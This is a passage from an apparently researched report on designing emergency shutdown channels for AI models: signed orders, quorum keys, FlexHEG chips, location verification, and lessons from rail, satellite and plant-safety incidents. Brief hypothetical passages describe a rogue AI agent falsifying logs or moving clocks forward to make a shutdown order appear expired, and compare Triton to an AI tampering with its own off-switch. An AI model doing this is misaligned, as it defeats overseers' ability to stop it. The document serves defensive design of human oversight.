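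Nvidia has since partly changed its position on tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool sends readings from each server to an Nvidia service. It only reads data, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations. The tool is not a kill switch, but these customers can no longer decline it, and the option to decline was an important part of Reber's distinction.

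### Chip-security bills up to December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, days after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the committee's version as light regulation that did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown. In May the Senate passed a different measure, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected and puts nothing in the chips, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

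Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026) offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* for the House version on 28 June. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software that checks location, a regular inspection, or a signed statement from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for.

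Under Huizenga's wording, nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only in certain places). This is weaker than CAIS Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, because a law that does not direct an official to do something may still leave him free to do it. The text also preserves the Secretary's other export-control powers and lets him require "enhanced" mechanisms after studying ways to prevent unauthorised use. A future Secretary who wanted an off-switch could argue that the law allows him to require one, though the disclaimer would be strong evidence that Congress had not intended this.

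In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill would probably include the Act and two other measures to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. All three were in the Senate version by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put them in the final package, which Congress had not yet passed. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed very little, so the disclaimer about kill switches has probably survived.

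Even if it becomes law, the Act will not give anyone a way to turn off a chip. Huizenga's text also excludes chips inside the United States, so it could not help with a rogue agent running in Virginia or Texas. The Act's most useful contribution to an emergency shutdown would be the record the Secretary may keep of where each exported chip is and who is using it. Colgan and colleagues list difficulty finding the hardware as one reason a court order might fail. The record could help American officials locate chips abroad, but they would still need the local government's help to shut them down.

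## Authenticating an order, limiting its reach and withdrawing it

Data centre operators, at home or abroad, have to decide whether to act on a message ordering them to shut down. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had no end date, set no conditions for ending it and was worded so broadly that it covered nearly everyone. Cryptography would not have fixed these problems, so improving the shutdown channel has to start with the form of the order itself.

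### A form for shutdown orders

The entries below continue the earlier example, in which a ministry orders a data centre at 2 a.m. to stop serving one model from one site for 24 hours. All of them are illustrative, including the statute.

| Field | Entry | Forgery or error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Commerce ministry, duty officer, key 7 | An impostor with a copied letterhead |
| Legal basis | Emergency Computing Act, section 12 | A real official using a power she does not have |
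| Target | Model X, version 2.1, and models derived from it | Stopping the wrong model, or missing a copy |
| Territory | Site B only | Someone widening "one site" to "all sites" |
| Action | Stop answering requests; keep weights and logs | The operator cutting power to the whole building or wiping evidence |
| Sequence number | 42 | Replay of an old order |
| Start | 5 March, 02:10 UTC | An order taking effect too early, or a dispute over when it began |
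| Expiry | 6 March, 02:10 UTC | An order that everyone forgets to end |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Named testing body confirms that the fault is fixed | Haggling over unrelated demands |

The ministry signs all nine fields together. If it signed them separately, an attacker could combine "all sites" from one genuine order with the target of another, and every signature would still be valid. The manager's software should also reject an order with an empty field, because guessing the missing value could turn a narrow order into a broad one.

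An order could easily include two more fields, one naming the recipient and one marking exercises. Naming the recipient would prevent anyone from reusing the order at a different data centre, where it would otherwise look just as genuine. Marking exercises would keep a drill from stopping a live service. The Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for public warnings, already requires senders to mark whether each message is real, an exercise or a test.

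The target is the hardest field to fill in. The ministry could identify the model by a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the weights. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so the manager would not stop the wrong model. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the order would not cover a slightly fine-tuned copy. Adding "and models derived from it" would cover such copies, but someone would then have to judge what counts as derived. Even a company looking at its own computers can miss a copy, as OpenAI did in July with one from a model family it thought it had shut down.

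To block replays, the operator records the highest sequence number it has accepted and refuses any order whose number is not higher. A jump from 41 to 43 also shows that order 42 did not arrive. However, a thief who held the signing key for a few minutes could send an order numbered 999,999,999, and the operator would then refuse every genuine order that followed. The software should therefore flag very large jumps for confirmation, and the ministry should start a new series whenever it replaces its key.

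### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature does not show that the signer was honest, had the facts right or acted freely. A minister who invents an emergency to punish a company can produce an order with a valid signature, and so can an official acting under threat of violence. A court can test the order's legal basis, but usually only after the service has stopped.

Some burglar alarms have a duress code, which seems to switch the alarm off but silently calls the police. A ministry could give its officers a similar duress signature. But every recipient's software would have to recognise it, and with hundreds of recipients the secret would probably leak to the people it was meant to fool.

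Signers can also be wrong about what they are signing. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve the transfer. The thieves had altered the signers' web interface, so the signers approved a different transaction from the one they saw. Officials who sign a shutdown order should read the order's fields on a separate device that an intruder in the ministry's network cannot alter.

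### How many signatures

Suppose that an order needs *k* of *n* signatures, and that each key has a probability *p* of being stolen, independently of the others. The binomial formula gives the chance that a thief holds enough keys to forge an order:

P(forged) = Σ (n choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Here "n choose i" is the number of ways to pick *i* keys out of *n*. A genuine order fails if at least *n* − *k* + 1 holders are unreachable. The same formula gives the probability of this failure, with *q*, the chance that any one holder is unreachable, in place of *p* and the sum starting at *n* − *k* + 1.

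In a 3-of-5 quorum where each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least three are stolen is about 1 in 100,000. The largest term in that sum is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99². If each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable, the order fails about 0.9% of the time. The table applies these illustrative figures to every possible quorum of five.

| Signatures needed, out of 5 | Chance that a thief can forge an order | Chance that a genuine order fails |
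|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 2 | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 | About 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 | About 1 in 20 million | 8% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |

The 10% figure is meaningful only for a specific deadline. Holders who nearly always answer within a day may be asleep when the ministry needs an answer within ten minutes. If each has a 40% chance of missing that deadline, an order that needs three of the five holders fails about 32% of the time.

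The calculation also assumes that thefts and absences are independent, but key holders tend to share offices, phone networks and suppliers. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flaw in the signing devices exposed all five keys at once, the risk of forgery under a 3-of-5 rule would rise about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 1,000. Requiring a fourth signature would barely reduce that risk and would make a genuine order far more likely to fail. A 2% chance of a phone outage that cuts off all five holders would raise the failure rate from 0.9% to 2.8%. Once about three signatures are required, the ministry would gain more by giving the holders devices from different makers, offices in different cities and a second means of contact than by adding signatures.

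The right number of signatures also depends on how much damage a forged order could do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests requiring a supermajority to change a whole system but fewer signatures to adjust one setting within a fixed range. In a similar shutdown channel, two of five key holders might be enough to stop one model at one site for 24 hours, while an order covering an entire cloud provider might need four. The recipient's software would refuse a two-signature order for anything larger than that first case, so a thief with two keys could do only limited harm.

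### Looking after the keys

The 1% risk of theft assumes that people look after the keys well. One of the best-documented examples is the key at the top of the Domain Name System, which turns internet names into network addresses. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps copies of this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. Volunteers from around the world control access to the smart cards that activate the devices, and at least three of each site's seven volunteers must take part. About four times a year, they meet for a key ceremony, where they follow a published script on camera to sign the next three months' working keys.

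In February 2020 ICANN postponed a key-signing ceremony because it couldn't open a safe. Then the pandemic stopped most of the volunteers from travelling. ICANN had several of them send their keys to its staff, and at the April ceremony it signed nine months' worth of working keys instead of three months' worth. This kept the system running but temporarily concentrated control in ICANN. Planners of an emergency channel should decide in advance whether they would accept such a compromise, since a crisis that calls for a shutdown might also ground flights or bring down phone networks.

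A ministry cannot wait for a quarterly ceremony before stopping a dangerous model, so it could use the ceremony to authorise working keys that duty officers can use at any hour. If someone steals a working key, the ceremony's key holders can cancel it and authorise another, and recipients do not have to change which top-level key they trust.

NIST's guidance on key management suggests using a private signing key for only one to three years. Replacement matters because unnoticed thefts add up. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen each year and the ministry never replaces any, a thief has about a 1 in 900 chance of holding three of the five after five years. Replacing all five keys every year reduces the chance of this happening at any point in that period to about 1 in 20,000.

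Replacing a key can also go wrong. ICANN planned to change its top key in October 2017 but waited a year because its data suggested that many network operators' systems were not ready to accept the new one. A data centre that missed a change of the ministry's key would reject genuine orders, and probably nobody would find out until an emergency. The ministry should publish each new key well ahead, have recipients accept both the old and new keys for a while, and send every recipient a harmless test order signed with the new one.

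The ministry would cancel a stolen key by publishing a signed list of cancelled keys, which recipients would check before acting on an order. Such lists already exist for the certificates that identify websites, and each gives the date by which the next is due, so a recipient can tell when a copy is out of date. A recipient who cannot get a current list cannot tell whether a key has been cancelled, and so risks obeying a forged order or ignoring a real one.

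Cancelling a stolen key should not automatically withdraw the orders officials signed with it, since a genuine order from before the theft may still be needed. A thief could backdate a forged order, but recipients can tell which orders predate the theft if the ministry lodges a hash of each one with an outside body as soon as it signs. The ministry should then use its new key to re-sign the genuine orders that are still in force.

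### FlexHEG: rules that only several parties can change

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would apply quorum signatures to the rules inside AI chips, so that a chip would accept new rules only when several authorised parties had signed them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed this in *Interim Report* (2024). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned a longer series, which followed in 2025.

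*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each accelerator shares a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data going to or from the accelerator passes through this processor, which can record, encrypt or block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the chip's secrets, including the private key it uses to sign claims about itself. The circuit could also burn out tiny fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. The design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, because a forged message could then destroy every chip it reached.

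The enclosure does not always need to destroy anything when someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne point out that tamper-evident seals are enough to verify what a chip has done, because inspectors can discount evidence from a damaged unit. Guaranteeing what a chip will do in future requires a destructive enclosure, because otherwise the owner could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

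When new rules arrive, the guarantee processor computes their hash and checks the attached signatures against stored public keys. It skips signatures from unknown signers and repeat signatures from the same signer, and accepts the rules once it has counted *k* valid signatures. Without the check for duplicates, one party could meet a quorum of three by signing three times.

For an agreement between states, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that all the approving states or blocs should sign any change to the chips' rules. Each set of rules would lapse after a period such as three months, and the chips would lock unless their owners installed a new set. A majority of the approvers could extend the current rules, so no single approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

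This creates an opportunity to cheat. All the approvers might agree on stricter rules while a few secretly sign an extension of the old ones for their own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring a large majority for extensions makes this harder, but with three approvers, any two could then refuse to extend and make demands of the third. Another remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a FlexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting documents. The details of how that would work still need research.

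The arrangement has serious weaknesses as an emergency brake. If every approver must agree to a new restriction, the one most willing to accept risk decides when it takes effect. Two of three approvers could stop all the chips by refusing an extension, but only when the current rules expired, which might be three months away. An approver that had secretly found a way round the protection on its own chips could veto the repair and remain the only one free of the rules. One partial solution, based on Petrie and Aarne's variable thresholds, is for the approvers to agree beforehand that a smaller group may impose a short, narrow stop.

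Chips that lock completely would also stop harmless work. The designers consider having the chips fall back on permanent minimum rules instead, which might still allow small clusters of chips, or models that the approvers have already judged safe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares these rules to a bill of rights. But nobody could force owners to install a correction to permanent rules, so the approvers would have no way to withdraw approval from a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

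None of this exists as a product. *Memo* (2024), an early outline of the idea, expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG would displace older ones at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. They think modifying the network cards that connect accelerators would be quicker, and that others could build a tamper-evident enclosure in one to three years.

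### Checking location by signal delay

Limiting an order to one country requires a way to tell which chips are there. One way is the signal check that supporters of the Chip Security Act propose. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, would send the chip a fresh random number, and the chip would sign it and send it back.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its number, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. It is probably much closer, because cables take indirect routes and the chip takes time to sign the reply. Radio and laser signals through air or space travel about 50% faster, which raises the strict limit to 1,500 kilometres.

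The owner can delay a chip's reply by holding it back or sending it on a longer route, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply proves nothing about where the chip is, because the owner can make a chip next door to the landmark appear to be on the other side of the world. An owner can show that a chip is not in Shanghai by having it reply quickly to a landmark in Frankfurt, but if the owner won't cooperate, nobody can use delays to rule out any location.

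Avellar and Grunewald warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that smugglers might also shorten the delay by using private fibre and faster connections. The signal would still obey the physical limit, but a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays would underestimate the distance. An attacker who takes over a landmark can report any time they choose. The measurement also locates the chip's private key rather than the chip itself, so a thief who extracts the key can leave it near the landmark and move the chip elsewhere.

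Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are both within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, so a single measurement with that margin can't confirm that a chip is covered by an order limited to Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining delays from several landmarks to narrow the area. The precision of about 50 miles that the Act's supporters promise would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmark would have to be close by and the route nearly direct. Petrie and colleagues think that identifying the country is typically the best one can expect unless a landmark is very near the chip.

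An order that stops "all chips in country A" is easy to evade because a slow reply doesn't prove where a chip is. Letting chips run only if they can prove they are in a permitted area would work better. But a chip with a poor connection would then stop even if it was in a permitted area, and whoever runs the landmarks could disable a particular chip by ignoring it. To make this abuse harder, Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips contact landmarks anonymously and accept answers from landmarks run by several states.

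Location checks are much closer to practical use than FlexHEG. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The checks would work only once the chips were installed and connected, so they would miss any that smugglers diverted on the way.

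Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest to a commercial version. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that in December 2025 an Nvidia official described a feature that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The tool is now generally available, and TecnoAndroid reports that it can cryptographically verify a chip's identity on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

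It is less clear what Nvidia learns. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that the tool "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". The tool mainly lets honest customers show auditors what they have, and a smuggler has no reason to install it.

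Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the act's location requirement, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment. Its trade association had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) also reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

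### Ending an order

An expiry date limits the damage from a false order, because service can resume the next day even if nobody admits the mistake. But in a real emergency, the order may expire too soon. If the ministry renews a 24-hour order every day for a month, with one attempt each day using the 3-of-5 quorum above, there is about a 23% chance that at least one renewal will fail. The ministry could avoid most of this risk by collecting signatures a day early, or by making later orders longer once officials have had time to examine the evidence.

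When an order expires, the ban should lift but the machines should not restart automatically, because someone still needs to check that the fault is gone. The operator should time the order with a clock that the stopped system cannot reach. An agent that could falsify a company's logs might also move the company's clock forward and make the order appear to have expired.

If the danger passes early, the ministry can withdraw the order. The withdrawal needs a signature and a new, higher sequence number, and it should identify the order it ends, so that nobody can use an old withdrawal to restart a different model. A withdrawal can also be partial, as when the Commerce Department let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before it lifted the rest of the controls.

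The power to restart a model should be separate from the power to stop it, as with a developer's own pauses. Here, the reason is that the officials who ordered the stop may be slow to admit they were wrong. A court or a technical regulator could authorise the restart, with its own keys and a deadline for deciding. Someone who stole the keys for stopping a model would then be unable to restart one. If the restart authority lost its keys, the order would still end on its expiry date.

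If the order was a forgery, the ministry only needs to confirm that it never sent the order, and the developer should not have to prove that its model is safe. The ministry's confirmation should need as many signatures as the order itself, or an attacker with fewer keys could disown a genuine order and put a dangerous model back into service.

Before it agrees to a restart, the authority will want evidence that the operator obeyed. According to Petrie and colleagues, a guarantee processor could sign a statement that its chip had been idle or switched off, and could also sign records of the work the chip did. If the recorded work across all the chips adds up to everything the data centre could have done in that time, there was no spare capacity for the banned model. This accounting covers only chips the authority knows about, so it cannot show that nobody ran a copy in another building.

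Inspections require no new hardware, but an operator may try to deceive the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to Supermicro, who allegedly displayed dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector checking that machines are off would be especially easy to deceive, because dummy servers are off too. She should have the staff start a random sample of the machines, disconnected from the network, and have each chip sign a fresh random number. For remote inspections, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor direct a staff member who carries a camera and request unpredictable actions, such as holding up a code, to rule out recorded or AI-generated video.

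### When nobody can verify the order

Suppose the night manager receives a phone call instead of a signed order, and the ministry's switchboard does not answer. She must decide whether to shut the system down without knowing if the call is genuine. Let *P* be the probability that the order is both genuine and justified, *C* the loss a needless stop would cause, and *H* the harm a justified stop would avert, minus the loss it would cause.

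If she complies, the expected loss is (1 − *P*) × *C*, because she will sometimes stop the model for nothing. If she refuses, it is *P* × *H*. She should therefore comply when *P* × *H* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

P > C / (C + H)

Suppose a needless stop costs $1 million and a justified one prevents $19 million of harm. She should then comply if *P* is above 5%. If both figures are $10 million, the threshold is 50%. *P* is the chance that the call is genuine multiplied by the chance that a genuine order would be justified. If she puts these at 60% and 50%, *P* is 30%.

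She may also be able to check before complying. If checking takes *t* minutes and a real emergency does *h* of damage per minute, waiting costs *P* × *h* × *t* on average. A reliable check saves (1 − *P*) × *C* compared with complying at once. With *P* at 30%, *C* at $2 million, *h* at $100,000 and *t* at 10 minutes, waiting costs $300,000 and saves $1.4 million, so she should check first. Meanwhile she could take a milder step, such as cutting the model's network connection while leaving its machines on, which takes less evidence to justify because its *C* is lower.

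Hoaxers can exploit the rule if the manager relies on the caller's estimate of *H*. Someone who claims that millions will die pushes the threshold close to zero, so she should estimate the harm from what she can see herself, such as unusual traffic or warnings from other companies. Even then, if she obeys every call for which *P* exceeds 5%, successful hoaxes will encourage more. *P* falls as hoaxes multiply, and once it drops below 5% she should ignore all unverified calls, including real ones. Signed orders prevent this by letting her tell real orders from hoaxes.

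The rule also assumes that the manager weighs everyone's losses equally, but her company pays for a needless stop, while strangers suffer most of the harm if she wrongly refuses. Suppose *C* is $10 million and *H* is $90 million, of which her company would bear only a tenth. Stopping is then better for society if the order is more than 10% likely to be real, but better for the company only if that probability exceeds about 53%. The company's threshold would fall if the government promised to compensate operators who stop in good faith on a reasonable belief that an order is real. Compensation should require evidence that the operator tried to check the order, because otherwise operators would have little reason to question a forged one.

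## Forged, mistaken and abusive shutdowns in other sectors

Railway staff in Poland who see danger on the line can broadcast an analogue radio signal called radio-stop, which automatically triggers the emergency brakes on trains within range that are tuned to the channel. The signal does not identify its sender, and drivers cannot assess a suspicious order before the brakes are applied.

### Poland's radio-stop signal

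On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody used the radio-stop signal to halt more than 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-west Poland. Traffic resumed at about two in the morning, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. More false signals followed around Białystok that Sunday. *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* reports that the network operator, PKP PLK, recorded others in four regions on Monday. Officials counted nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed, according to Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023).

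Police in Białystok arrested two men aged 24 and 29, one of them a serving police officer, on suspicion of sending the signal three times that Sunday morning. The police force dismissed the officer, and a court ordered both men held for three months, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023). The signals continued on Monday in other parts of the country, so other people must have been sending them too. Many people suspected Moscow because railway staff reportedly heard the Russian national anthem over their radios, but Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) cites a cybersecurity website's view that the whole affair was most likely a prank.

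The authorities had known about the weakness for years before it made international news. The Polish railway magazine Z Biegiem Szyn reports that the rail regulator had been recording about 500 unlawful stop signals a year. In its report for 2018, the regulator warned that outsiders could easily send such a simple signal and that thieves were using it to halt freight trains.

The quickest remedy needed no new equipment. Ireneusz Merchel, then head of PKP PLK, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that after each signal the dispatcher and the driver now check with each other whether it came from their area. If it didn't, the trains move off within minutes. Every signal still triggers the brakes, so a genuine warning works as before, but a forged one causes a much shorter delay.

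Replacing the radios has been far slower. Merchel announced in 2023 that the company would speed up the change from analogue to digital sets, at a total cost of about 200 million zloty, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*. The infrastructure ministry made PKP PLK report its progress every month from that November, and in February 2024 asked the defence ministry for help. In a letter to parliament, Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025) said that PKP PLK was replacing 500 old sets with ones that could use a modified signal, which would be harder to imitate. Trains could switch to that signal only after successful tests and with the train companies' agreement. Turning off the analogue system completely would have to wait for GSM-R, a digital railway radio network. The ministry could not give a completion date because PKP PLK and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule.

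From March 2024, a man in Wrocław used the radio-stop system to halt trains on the city's bridges. Officers caught him in the act on 3 April 2025, after an operation involving the domestic security agency (ABW), military counter-intelligence and the cybercrime police. ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* (2025) describes the stops as creating a risk of a large-scale transport disaster. Merchel had insisted that radio-stop only ever prevents danger. That may be true in most places, but a halt on a bridge is harder to dismiss as a delay.

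GSM-R was due to cover about 1,500 kilometres of line by February 2026, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). The main installation project is meant to cover about 13,800 kilometres. Most of the network still relied on the old signal two and a half years after the attacks.

The new system can also stop trains needlessly. An expert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* points out that trains brake when they lose contact with GSM-R, and that one control centre serves many more trains than a forged radio-stop signal can reach. Sumiła (2023), in *Disturbance Of Trains Movement Under The ERTMS Control System*, looks for the causes of unintended braking under the European train-control system, which includes GSM-R. Like the expiring licences proposed for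 AI chips, the digital system triggers a stop when expected messages don't arrive, so an attacker can cause one by blocking messages instead of forging them.

If railway staff send 100 genuine warnings a year using a stop signal that outsiders forge 500 times a year, each signal has a one in six chance of being real. The trains should still brake, because a needless stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes, while a missed warning could kill many people. An AI service could adopt the same policy of stopping first and checking afterwards only if its stops caused equally little disruption.

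### Brake signals on American trains

In July 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned about the radio link between a locomotive and the device at the rear of its train, which can apply the brakes from that end. The link protects each message with a checksum, a short value calculated from the message, which catches accidental transmission errors. But anyone can calculate a correct checksum, so it does not identify the sender.

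An attacker could use a weakness in the radio protocol linking the front and rear of a train to make the train stop suddenly or its brakes fail, according to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025). The flaw could therefore cause a false shutdown or make a real one fail. CISA knew of no case of anyone exploiting it, and an attacker would have to be within radio range of the train.

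Several manufacturers build devices to the same standard, so none of them can fix the flaw alone. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says no software fix is planned. The railways' trade association is working on new equipment and protocols. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025) reports in its headline that the industry had known about the problem for 20 years. If many data centres adopt a common format for shutdown orders, a flaw in it could be just as hard to fix, unless the format lets them replace its signature method without replacing the equipment.

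### A bad update and an alleged hidden lock

A faulty software update, not an attack, caused Poland's largest railway stoppage of recent years. On 17 March 2022 a supplier loaded the update into the centres that control signals and points, and it made them handle the date wrongly. The fault hit 13 of PKP PLK's 23 regional divisions. The operator cancelled 457 trains, and another 1,328 ran late by an average of about 97 minutes, according to *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024) by NIK, Poland's state audit office. The update disrupted many times more trains than the forged signals did in August 2023.

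It also came three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the railway was on heightened alert for terrorism and cyberattacks. An attack must have seemed a reasonable explanation. People who run an AI shutdown channel could face the same uncertainty, since a fault and an attack may look alike for the first few hours.

The auditors found that the infrastructure minister had not treated the breakdown as a crisis and had no effective way to direct the railway companies. PKP PLK charged the supplier 272,000 zloty in contractual penalties, or about two zloty per minute of delay. Penalties that small give a supplier little financial reason to test its updates more carefully.

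In another Polish case, the maker of some trains allegedly programmed them to break down. A regional operator, Koleje Dolnośląskie, had given the maintenance work to a rival company, and several trains would not run after servicing although nothing seemed to be wrong with them. The rival hired hackers to examine the software. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* recounts that they found conditions that would immobilise a train, such as spending more than ten days at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. The manufacturer denies sabotaging the trains. If the hackers are right, the maker had built an undisclosed off-switch into the trains and was using it to win back maintenance contracts. Nvidia's critics in Beijing made a similar accusation about its chips but published no comparable analysis.

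### Genuine commands from an intruder: Viasat

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite internet modems across Europe stopped working. The modems used KA-SAT, a network owned by the American company Viasat. An intruder had used a misconfigured remote-access system to enter the part of the network that engineers use to manage the modems.

The intruder then sent the modems ordinary management commands that overwrote essential data in their memory, leaving them unable to connect. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes the commands as "legitimate", meaning that the network was built to send them and the modems to obey them. Starting at about 04:15 UTC, large numbers of modems dropped off the network over about 45 minutes.

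Signing the commands would have helped only if the intruder could not reach the signing system. Limiting how many modems one command could change would have worked better, because engineers might have noticed the first few hundred failures and intervened. The resulting delay is usually acceptable for ordinary maintenance but may not be for an emergency shutdown. A cloud provider could meet both needs by limiting its everyday management tools and letting only a separate channel, which requires more signatures, stop everything at once.

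Network boundaries limited the damage. The attack affected one consumer section of KA-SAT, which another company, Skylogic, operated for Viasat. It did not reach the government and mobility customers whom Viasat managed directly, or Viasat's other networks. But in Germany the turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power automatically.

Restoring service took much longer than stopping it. Viasat's network was largely stable within hours and fully so within several days. A factory reset could repair the modems, but many could not be repaired remotely because they could no longer connect to the network. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements within five weeks. It had to work through distributors because it sold wholesale and often did not know who the end customers were. An AI shutdown channel could fail in the same way if the order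 to stop also cut the connection needed to receive the order to resume.

Several governments attributed the attack to Russia, which has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

### Triton and the attack on a plant's safety system

Chemical plants and refineries have a safety system separate from the computers that run daily production. Its controllers shut the process down if a reading such as temperature or pressure becomes dangerous. In 2017 attackers installed malicious software, which investigators later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

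The attackers apparently wanted the plant's safety shutdown to fail. In an indictment unsealed in March 2022, the US Justice Department alleges that the software was designed to let them make the safety system behave unsafely while appearing to work normally. If they had then pushed the plant into a dangerous state, nothing would have stopped it automatically. The department charged Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. He has not stood trial.

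Instead, the software caused two false shutdowns, in June and August. Each time, it caused a fault, the controllers entered their safe state, and the plant stopped. After the June shutdown, staff found no sign of an attack and restarted the plant. Investigators did not find the malicious software until August, so the attackers had at least two more months inside the safety system.

The security company FireEye, which investigated, reported that the controllers had tripped when a check found a mismatch between the programs running on their duplicate processors. The check protected the plant, although the people who designed it may never have imagined such an attack. Each controller also has a physical key switch that can block reprogramming, but this safeguard failed because staff had left the switches in the position that allows it.

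Triton is the closest precedent for an AI that interferes with its own off-switch. An AI shutdown channel could copy the duplicate processors and the physical switch, but someone would have to check regularly that the switch was in the right position. Staff would also need to treat an unexplained stop as possible evidence of tampering and find its cause before restarting.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

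On 13 January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency began an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The recorded message he played to the warning officers wrongly included the words "This is not a drill", according to MPR News (2018). The message also said it was an exercise, but one officer believed an attack was under way. At 8:07 a.m. he sent a real alert to mobile phones, televisions and radios across the state, telling people to seek shelter from an incoming ballistic missile.

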